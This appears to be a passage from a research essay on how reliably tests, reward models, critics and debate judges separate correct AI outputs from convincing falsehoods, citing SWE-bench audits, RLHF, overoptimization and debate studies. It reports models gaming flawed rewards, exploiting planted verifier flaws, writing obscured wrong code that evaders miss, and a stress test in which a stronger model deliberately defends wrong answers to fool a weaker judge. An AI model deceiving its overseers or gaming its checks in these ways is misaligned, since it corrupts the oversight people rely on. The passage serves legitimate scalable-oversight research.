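Programming by example has an even larger accepted set. The user types one or more examples of a result, and the software looks for a program that produces them and applies it to the rest of the data. Microsoft Excel has offered this since 2013 as FlashFill.

Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, describe a user with a column of names who types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". More than ten million programs in FlashFill's language fit this example. They differ, among other things, in whether the "r" in "Mr." is a fixed letter or comes from the name. A program that uses the first letter of the name in lower case gives the right output for Roger but turns Simon into "Ms. Simon". FlashFill finds over a thousand ways to take the "r" from the name, all of them wrong, so only about one in a thousand of the programs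 that fit is correct.

An earlier version of FlashFill chose the smallest and simplest program that fitted the user's examples. Singh and Gulwani replaced this rule with a ranking learned from other tasks, drawing on 175 from Excel's product team and help forums. The average number of examples a user had to give fell from 4.17 to 1.48. In one test with 123 new tasks, one example was enough for 91 under the learned ranking and for none under the old rule.

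The accepted set after one example was the same under both rankings, so preferring simple programs doesn't automatically mean preferring correct ones. No single rule about short pieces of text would have worked either, because the "r" in "Mr." should be a fixed letter, but the "M" should come from the name if the user shortens "Mark Sipser" to "M.Sipser". The learned ranking combines clues such as capitalization and the length of the piece. It reflects what spreadsheet users usually want, so it would presumably help less with an unusual request.

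Singh and Gulwani also describe a trade-off similar to the one that larger search spaces create in program repair. A richer programming language can handle more tasks, but users have to give more examples to rule out wrong programs.

### Patches by language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human code, so they should favour correct patches far more strongly than GenProg did. The usual test of this has been SWE-bench, which takes reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

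Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the passing patches from three AI tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of these patches failed.

To find errors that no existing test caught, the researchers had a language model compare each patch with the developer's and write tests that only one of the two would pass. They found such tests for 29.6 per cent of the passing patches. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches are wrong. The true share could be higher, because they counted only clear errors and their method can miss differences.

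In one example, a bug made the mathematics library SymPy reject real coordinates as imaginary in a certain mode. The AI's patch switched off the check in that mode, so SymPy accepted imaginary coordinates too. This is much the same mistake as in the libtiff patch that removed the overflow check.

An error rate of 11 per cent means about eight correct patches for every wrong one, whereas Long and Rinard found hundreds of wrong patches for every correct one. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Long and Rinard counted every passing patch that their systems found, while Wang and colleagues examined at most one patch per task from each tool. Wrong patches that could pass SWE-bench's tests may well be just as numerous, in which case the AI tools do better because they seldom write them. The older study's nearest equivalent to one patch per task is Prophet's first passing patch, which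 was correct for 15 of 22 bugs.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three of the projects review the patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models, ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

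To make the adjustment, METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR treated 68 per cent as a full score. Because they rejected about a third of the patches known to be good, a rejection is weak evidence that a patch is wrong.

The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code, and these are convincing falsehoods. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, but such patches can still work correctly. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could respond to comments. METR's result is therefore compatible with the estimate of 11 per cent, and does not mean that half of the passing patches are incorrect.

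It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments is growing. The share of tasks with an acceptable patch rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the uncertainty is large. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and METR notes that later ones might do better.

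Another option is to have a language model pick out the wrong programs, but the models available in 2024 were not very good at it. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave models equal numbers of correct programs and wrong ones that had passed a weak check, such as one tenth of a set of tests. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 classified about 60 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 50, and they tended to call wrong programs correct. GPT-4 reached about 80 per cent. Models were no worse at judging their own errors than those of other models. Wrong programs from one model were generally hard for the others to judge too, so a second model would probably have missed many of the same errors. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are likely out of date.

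### Tests that reject correct patches

A test suite can also reject a valid patch. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the problems, but because the sample was small, the true rate could be as high as about 19 per cent.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much higher rate of faulty tasks among the hardest ones. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

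In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the solution. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function a different one. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task's description covers a single problem with a SymPy function, but its tests cover three problems.

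Even if all the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are sound, about 16 per cent of the benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10 per cent. The 59.4 per cent figure can't be extended to the unaudited tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure.

Tests like these shrink the accepted set by removing correct patches, while the convincing falsehoods may stay. If half of a model's patches are correct, and the tests accept all of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the others, then 91 per cent of the accepted patches are correct. If the tests instead reject three quarters of the correct patches and still accept 10 per cent of the others, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.5 and only 71 per cent of the accepted patches are correct. The model's pass rate falls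 from 55 to 17.5 per cent, so the tests look stricter, even though passing them is now weaker evidence that a patch is correct.

A model can still meet a hidden requirement if it has memorized the developer's patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced some of the developers' fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word.

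Memory of this kind makes a passing patch more likely to be correct, because the developer's patch is the right answer. But it helps only with problems whose solutions were in the training data. For new problems, the share of passing patches that are wrong may be higher than the SWE-bench studies found.

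## Experiments that optimize against a fallible judge

Researchers can also train a model to win a judge's approval on problems with known solutions, then check how many of its answers are right. Unlike Long and Rinard's patch counts, such an experiment measures the answers a search found, not how many convincing falsehoods it could have found. It therefore provides evidence about steps 5 and 6 of the counting argument but doesn't test step 4.

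### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In one task, a model read a question about a long text, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers with the text in front of them took up to three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators saw 250 questions per task, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

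Human verdicts were too expensive to use in training, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming tasks, they rewarded passing the benchmark's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

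| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general reward model. On balance, training displaced few correct answers and mainly made wrong ones more acceptable. The false acceptance rates show this most clearly, because they cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had only one wrong option, so the model had argued for the same answer both times, and only the argument had become more convincing. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

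The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds on average against 540, so they had not become careless. In one case, the original program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easy to see in a short function. The later program passed only 26.8 per cent, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote, and its tangled loops made its error hard to see. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and false acceptance rose much less, so the flawed reward was probably responsible.

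This fits Wentworth's idea that effort goes into the qualities a judge can see. It is weaker evidence that convincing falsehoods crowd out correct answers, because a question with two options has only one wrong answer.

### The missing texts

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the training software had cut the reading texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. GPT-4o judged that for 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the texts. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

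A reward model without access to the text gives a true answer and a false one the same score if their arguments are equally good. By the reweighting formula, training on equal scores doesn't favour the true answer, so the model being trained could raise its score only by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full text to both the model and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but removed the texts, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the texts.

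The correction does not refute all of the original claim. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how persuasive the remaining wrong answers were. They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. Wen and colleagues had mostly reported rising approval with flat accuracy, which this definition excludes.

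A version of the critique on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that hiding the text from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The second point fairly describes a weak judge, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also lack the text.

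The programming result holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in programming. The reward for programs came from two easy tests, and limited testing had also produced convincing falsehoods in GenProg's patches.

### How true quality rises and falls

Wen and colleagues compared results before and after training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had earlier measured what happens in between, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every level of selection pressure would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language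 model against the smaller reward models, either by keeping the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

As pressure increased, the true score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the results:

> best of n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

> reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose true score is set to zero. The constants α and β describe the early gain and the later harm, and differ between the methods. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the gain peaked at n = 100, it would fall to zero at about n = 5 million. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using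 data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reward models were more robust to optimization when they were larger or trained on more data. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at nearly the same divergence. In this experiment, the quality of the judge had much more influence than the quality of the source on when further optimization began to lower the true score.

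Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because if the true value and the judge's independent errors both follow bell curves, the true value keeps rising as optimization continues. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

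A few convincing falsehoods are enough to cause this fall if they score highest, as with Armstrong's siren worlds, so the fall does not show that such falsehoods are common. The experiment also leaves out human error, because a reward model stood in for the truth. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for systems able to manipulate the judge.

Later work has extended the curves. Direct alignment algorithms train on preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and found that performance grows roughly as

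> √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes log M, allowing more brings no further gain. To double the useful amount, developers would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, and performance would rise by only about 40 per cent.

### Resampling until the tests pass

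With a judge that only accepts or rejects, a developer can keep drawing answers until one passes. This raised hopes that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one given enough attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that repeated attempts can raise a weak model's accuracy only so far. They had models solve short Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The benchmarks' original tests served as the judge, and much larger test sets showed which passing programs were correct.

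The ceiling on accuracy is the chance that an accepted output is correct, which depends on both the model's base distribution and the tests. Suppose that each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of being correct and a 10 per cent chance of being a convincing falsehood, and that the tests reject the rest. Accuracy is 30 per cent with one attempt and approaches 75 per cent as the number of attempts grows. It can't go higher, because rejections don't change the distribution that new attempts come from. A stronger model that is right 80 per cent of the time on its first attempt therefore stays ahead, however many attempts the weaker model gets.

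Weaker models had lower ceilings, and for several of them the ceiling was below what GPT-4o achieved with one attempt. All the models faced the same tests, so each problem had the same accepted set for all of them. The models differed in how often they wrote the convincing falsehoods in that set. This is evidence against step 5 of the counting argument, as are the different results of SPR and Prophet on the same candidate patches.

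The share of false programs among accepted ones also grew with the number of attempts allowed, because models solved easy problems early and were left with hard ones. Suppose an attempt at an easy problem is correct 90 per cent of the time and a convincing falsehood 1 per cent of the time, while an attempt at a hard problem is correct 1 per cent of the time and a convincing falsehood 4 per cent of the time. With one attempt at each, about 5 per cent of accepted programs are false. With unlimited attempts, the share rises to about 41 per cent, and nearly all of the false programs are answers to the hard problem.

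Whether extra attempts are worthwhile therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each incorrect one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all.

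Poor tests for some of the problems caused most of the effect. Some of the tests in the larger sets may also have been too strict, because the problems do not always specify how to handle unusual inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of judges used in reinforcement learning, cites an inspection of MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Only about half of those programs were actually wrong, so the true ceilings may be somewhat higher.

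### How often model judges are wrong

Gupta and Joshi also collected error rates for judges that are themselves trained models. Simple programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. One such program rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and accepted no wrong ones. Model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, though there are exceptions. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the two error rates using the odds rule.

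| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Likelihood ratio | Correct if accepted, when half of outputs are correct | Correct if accepted, when one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.5 | 71% | 22% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 30 | 97% | 77% |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 9.0 | 90% | 50% |
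| Weak judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 4.8 | 83% | 35% |

The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the judges. In particular, artificial errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. But the rows do show how much it matters what a judge is used for. The first two judges have similar values of J (the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the rate for incorrect ones), at 0.50 and 0.59. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training would proceed at similar speeds with either judge. But when a developer uses them to filter answers, acceptance by the second judge is about twelve times as strong evidence of correctness as acceptance by the first.

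A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a judge without an answer key accepted 32 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model and 83 per cent from a strong one. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, its likelihood ratio would fall from 3.1 for the weak model to 1.2 for the strong one. A strong model makes fewer errors, which may or may not make up for this drop. If half of the weak model's answers were correct, about 72 per cent of the strong model's would have to be correct for the judge's acceptance to be equally reliable.

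People can also get some model judges to accept empty or plainly wrong answers, and larger judges are not reliably harder to fool. A model in training may learn to exploit the same weakness.

### Runs where score and correctness diverge

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger its errors. Their clearest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who planted flaws in an otherwise accurate checker of arithmetic answers. Each flaw made the checker accept wrong answers that contained a particular feature. With one flaw, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent without it. With another, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. A third flaw worked only half the time, and the model did not exploit it.

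Adding the feature to any wrong answer could make the judge accept it, so convincing falsehoods were plentiful in all three cases. Their number therefore cannot explain why one flaw ruined the model and another did not. The damage instead tracked how often the model produced the feature before training, multiplied by how much extra reward the feature earned. These two quantities closely resemble the starting probability and the difference in scores in the reweighting formula.

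Judges with natural flaws gave mixed results in the training runs that Gupta and Joshi reviewed:

| Judge | Independently checked result |
|---|---|
| Model built to score reasoning steps, used to score whole answers | Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% |
| Language model giving yes-or-no verdicts | Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems |
| Majority vote among the model's own answers | Reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% while the reward rose |
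| Weak judge of medical answers | Errors grew from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria |
| Strong judge of medical answers | No such trend |
| Incomplete tests for Python programs | Held-out accuracy did not change, though the training score was inflated |

In the Python runs, which are especially relevant to the counting argument, the model wrote some wrong programs that passed the tests, but their share did not grow over 800 training steps. A correct program earned the same reward as a convincing falsehood, so the reward did not push the model toward the falsehood. A bug that passes one problem's tests also rarely helps with the next problem. In the yes-or-no runs that collapsed, by contrast, the model mostly ended up giving empty answers, which it could reuse on any question.

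Random mistakes often do less damage than errors a model can learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, a Qwen model still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, so not every model is this robust to wrong rewards.

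Another reason for caution about the good results is that 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model can improve on this benchmark even when the judge's verdicts contain no information, so its improvement is poor evidence that a fallible judge was good enough.

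## Experiments that give the judge more help

The judges in these training runs worked without help. Christiano expected that a judge would do much better with enough time and informed critics. Researchers have since tried giving judges extra checks, critics and opponents. They have also tried training authors to write work that is easy to check.

Help can make a judge stricter without making his acceptance more informative, as with the overly strict tests in SWE-bench. If a critic talks a reviewer out of accepting half of the correct proofs and half of the wrong ones he would have accepted, the likelihood ratio stays the same. The ratio rises only if help leads the judge to reject a larger share of the wrong answers he would have accepted than of the correct ones. Measuring this requires the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong answers, but many studies publish only overall accuracy.

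### Larger test suites

Adding tests can never let more incorrect programs through, because a program must still pass the old tests, but it can reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a sample of programming problems, adding generated tests reduced the average share of incorrect solutions that passed every test from 8.27 to 2.11 per cent. The number of problems where more than 5 per cent of incorrect solutions passed fell from 81 to 27. However, on 134 of the 257 problems with generated tests, the new tests also rejected some solutions known to be correct.

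The false acceptance rate fell to about a quarter of its old value, so the new tests would have had to reject about three quarters of the correct solutions to cancel the gain. On most problems, nearly all correct solutions still passed. The new tests clearly rejected a larger share of incorrect solutions than of correct ones, at least among solutions that already existed. A model trained against the larger test suites might make different errors.

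*CodeContests+* (2025) also treats test suites as judges and scores them on up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem, about 1.72 million in all. The suites in *AetherCode* (2025) get a perfect score by this method because they accept every correct solution that the developers collected and reject every incorrect one. They may still accept errors that nobody has submitted yet. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), researchers reran previously accepted contest submissions, and 4,013 failed at least one of several suites. Together, five suites written by coding agents caught 96.4 per cent of these, while 41 failed only the official tests. The 4,013 figure is a raw count taken before the researchers certified the failures as real errors, not a false acceptance rate.

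Every model tested on *OJBench* (2025) scored lower as the developers used more test cases. A falling score is weaker evidence that the extra tests are good, because scores would fall whether the tests rejected wrong programs or correct ones.

The share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on who writes them. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 model-written repairs to LeetCode, a programming site that runs its own hidden tests. All 216 had passed the inherited tests but differed from the reference solution. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.11 per cent above, which was a share of incorrect programs rather than accepted ones. A low share is also easier to reach in debugging, where the model starts from a program that is nearly right.

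### Combining weak judges

Few outputs come with tests that software can run. For the rest, developers can ask several fallible models for verdicts and combine them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges into a single judge called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct on MATH-500, on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and on average across these and two broader tests.

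| How the answer was chosen | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Ten leading reward models, equal weights | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

With equal weights, the ten reward models did little better than taking the first answer. Weaver did much better because it gives more weight to the more accurate judges. It needs only a few questions with known answers, and estimates each judge's accuracy mainly from how often the judges agree with one another.

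A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half the answers are correct, and three judges are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, whether the answer is correct or incorrect. If they err independently, the first and second agree on 74 per cent of answers, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces these three agreement rates, so anyone who knows the rates can work out the accuracies.

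The method fails when judges share errors. If the second judge is replaced with an exact copy of the third, the copies always agree, and each agrees with the first judge on 66 per cent of answers. The same calculation then gives the copies an accuracy of 100 per cent and the first judge, which is actually the best, only 66 per cent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping uninformative judges, which also made the remaining judges less correlated. They still found that each added judge helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Correlated misses of this kind also limit repeated checks.

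Success rates like these don't show how many right and wrong answers Weaver would accept if it were allowed to reject answers. It always picks one, so it was bound to be wrong on the 19 per cent of GPQA questions where none of the 100 answers was correct.

### Critics and the flaws they miss

A critic points the judge to a specific flaw instead of giving another verdict. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who saw these critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than they found alone. Help that argues *for* an output can have the opposite effect. In a 2024 experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, a language model's explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

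Summaries are fairly easy to check. Recchia and colleagues built five datasets of harder material, in which experts had marked the errors. They asked models to judge each solution without help and to name the flaw, which shows how good a critic each model would be. Two of the datasets illustrate the range:

- Adversarial MedQA has medical exam questions with GPT-4's own explanations. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-4 would get 80 per cent of them wrong.
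- GPQA Diamond Plus has a correct and a flawed solution to each science question. Experts reworked most of the flawed ones to make them more deceptive.

| Judge | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts flawed solutions | Likelihood ratio | Names the real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial MedQA* | | | | |
| One clinician | 92% | 56% | 1.7 | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 76% | 1.3 | 5% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 22% | 4.6 | 66% |
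| *GPQA Diamond Plus* | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 32% | 1.7 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 25% | 2.6 | 41% |
| o3-mini | 56% | 4% | 13 | 62% |

The clinicians who reviewed the medical answers could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. In the baseline, a clinician still accepted more than half of the flawed answers. The cases were unusually hard, and doctors sometimes disagreed with the official answers, although Recchia and colleagues excluded questions where neither reviewing clinician had chosen the official answer. Even so, many of the falsehoods here remained convincing after about half an hour of expert review.

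The last column shows that models often reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. GPT-4o rejected 75 per cent of the flawed science solutions but named the real first error in only 41 per cent, so it rejected at least a third of them on the basis of a wrong objection. A judge who checked such an objection might find it baseless and accept the error.

Critics also raise false alarms. On the science questions, o3-mini accepted almost no flawed solutions, but it rejected 44 per cent of the correct ones. As a critic, it would help only a judge who could tell its good objections from its bad ones. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

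A still harder test used explanations that reached the right verdict on a computer program through faulty reasoning. The best model, o3-mini, identified the faults in 24 per cent of these explanations, and human programmers did so in 26 per cent. The humans may have scored so low because the faults were ambiguous as well as hard to find.

### Opponents

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared debate between two systems with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues report that both human and model judges were more accurate with debate. In the human consultancies, many errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges in one experiment agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

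More recent experiments tested judges before and after giving them help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to assess claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used both people and models as judges.

| Judge and material | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
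| People, COVID-19 claims | One consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, 2026 experiment | Debate | 41.3% | 57.61% |
| GPT-5.2, 2026 experiment | Debate | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2026 experiment | Debate | 85.26% | 78.95% |

These figures are accuracies, not acceptance rates, so calculating a likelihood ratio from them requires an assumption about errors. If people err equally often on true and false claims, debate raised the ratio in the COVID-19 experiment from 1.7 to 2.3. If half the claims were true, 30 per cent of the claims accepted after debate would still be false.

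Consultancy did the most harm to people who began with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19. A consultant who disagreed with them talked many of them out of correct answers, lowering their accuracy from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent.

In the 2026 experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same accuracy, but debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and seems to have reduced Claude Sonnet 4's. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance (p = .068), and the evidence for GPT-5.2's gain is not much stronger (p = .044). The evidence that debate helped human judges is somewhat stronger (p = .028). If the pattern is real, a judge needs a certain level of ability before an opponent's arguments help more than they confuse.

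*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a use closer to Leike's plan, in which a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers so that developers can train on the labels. The researchers conclude that debate helps. They also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

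Stronger systems are a concern partly because they can win people over whether or not they are right. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. The experiments measured agreement, so they don't show that false positions are easier to argue for than true ones.

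Persuasion also doesn't have to rely on false claims. Hackenburg and others found in 2025 that the most persuasive models and prompts produced less accurate claims. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 per cent of a newer chatbot's claims passed the accuracy threshold, and inaccurate claims were not the main source of its persuasiveness. A judge who checked each of such a chatbot's claims would find few errors, but a selection of true claims can still support a false conclusion.

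### A stronger model defending wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether a weaker model would accept a stronger model's deliberate errors. A prover gives an answer along with subclaims that the judge can check. The judge can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge its weakest part. Language models play both roles, so the experiment did not test human judges.

For the stress test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 GPQA Diamond questions and instructions to defend a wrong option. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that did not know about the deception, and each exchange could last up to 12 rounds. When Sonnet chose a plausible wrong answer and argued for it, Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 answers (6.1 per cent). In a second condition, Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model and instructed to maintain a convincing defence. Haiku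 accepted 18 answers (9.1 per cent), although the difference could easily be chance.

Sonnet never defended a correct answer in the stress test, so there is no matching acceptance rate for correct answers. The closest figures come from runs where the prover was trying to answer correctly. In those figures, an answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a much harder set of questions.

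| Questions | Prover and judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) | 12 |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 0.8 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) | 2.0 |

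Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes than of its deliberate ones. The numbers are small, but a plausible explanation is that honest mistakes happen mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also likely to struggle. The deliberate errors covered all 198 questions, including many where Haiku could probably tell that the answer was wrong. The low rates in the stress test may therefore depend on easy questions, where people don't need a stronger system's help.

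The HLE results fit this explanation. With the same prover and judge, the likelihood ratio fell from 4.5 to 0.8, so Haiku's acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. On the same questions, a more capable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still accepted correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, but it accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

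Zhang and colleagues also warn that the stress test covers only two fixed strategies, so it does not bound what an adaptive prover could achieve. A model trained on Haiku's verdicts would have thousands of attempts to find a better strategy.

### Training authors to be checkable

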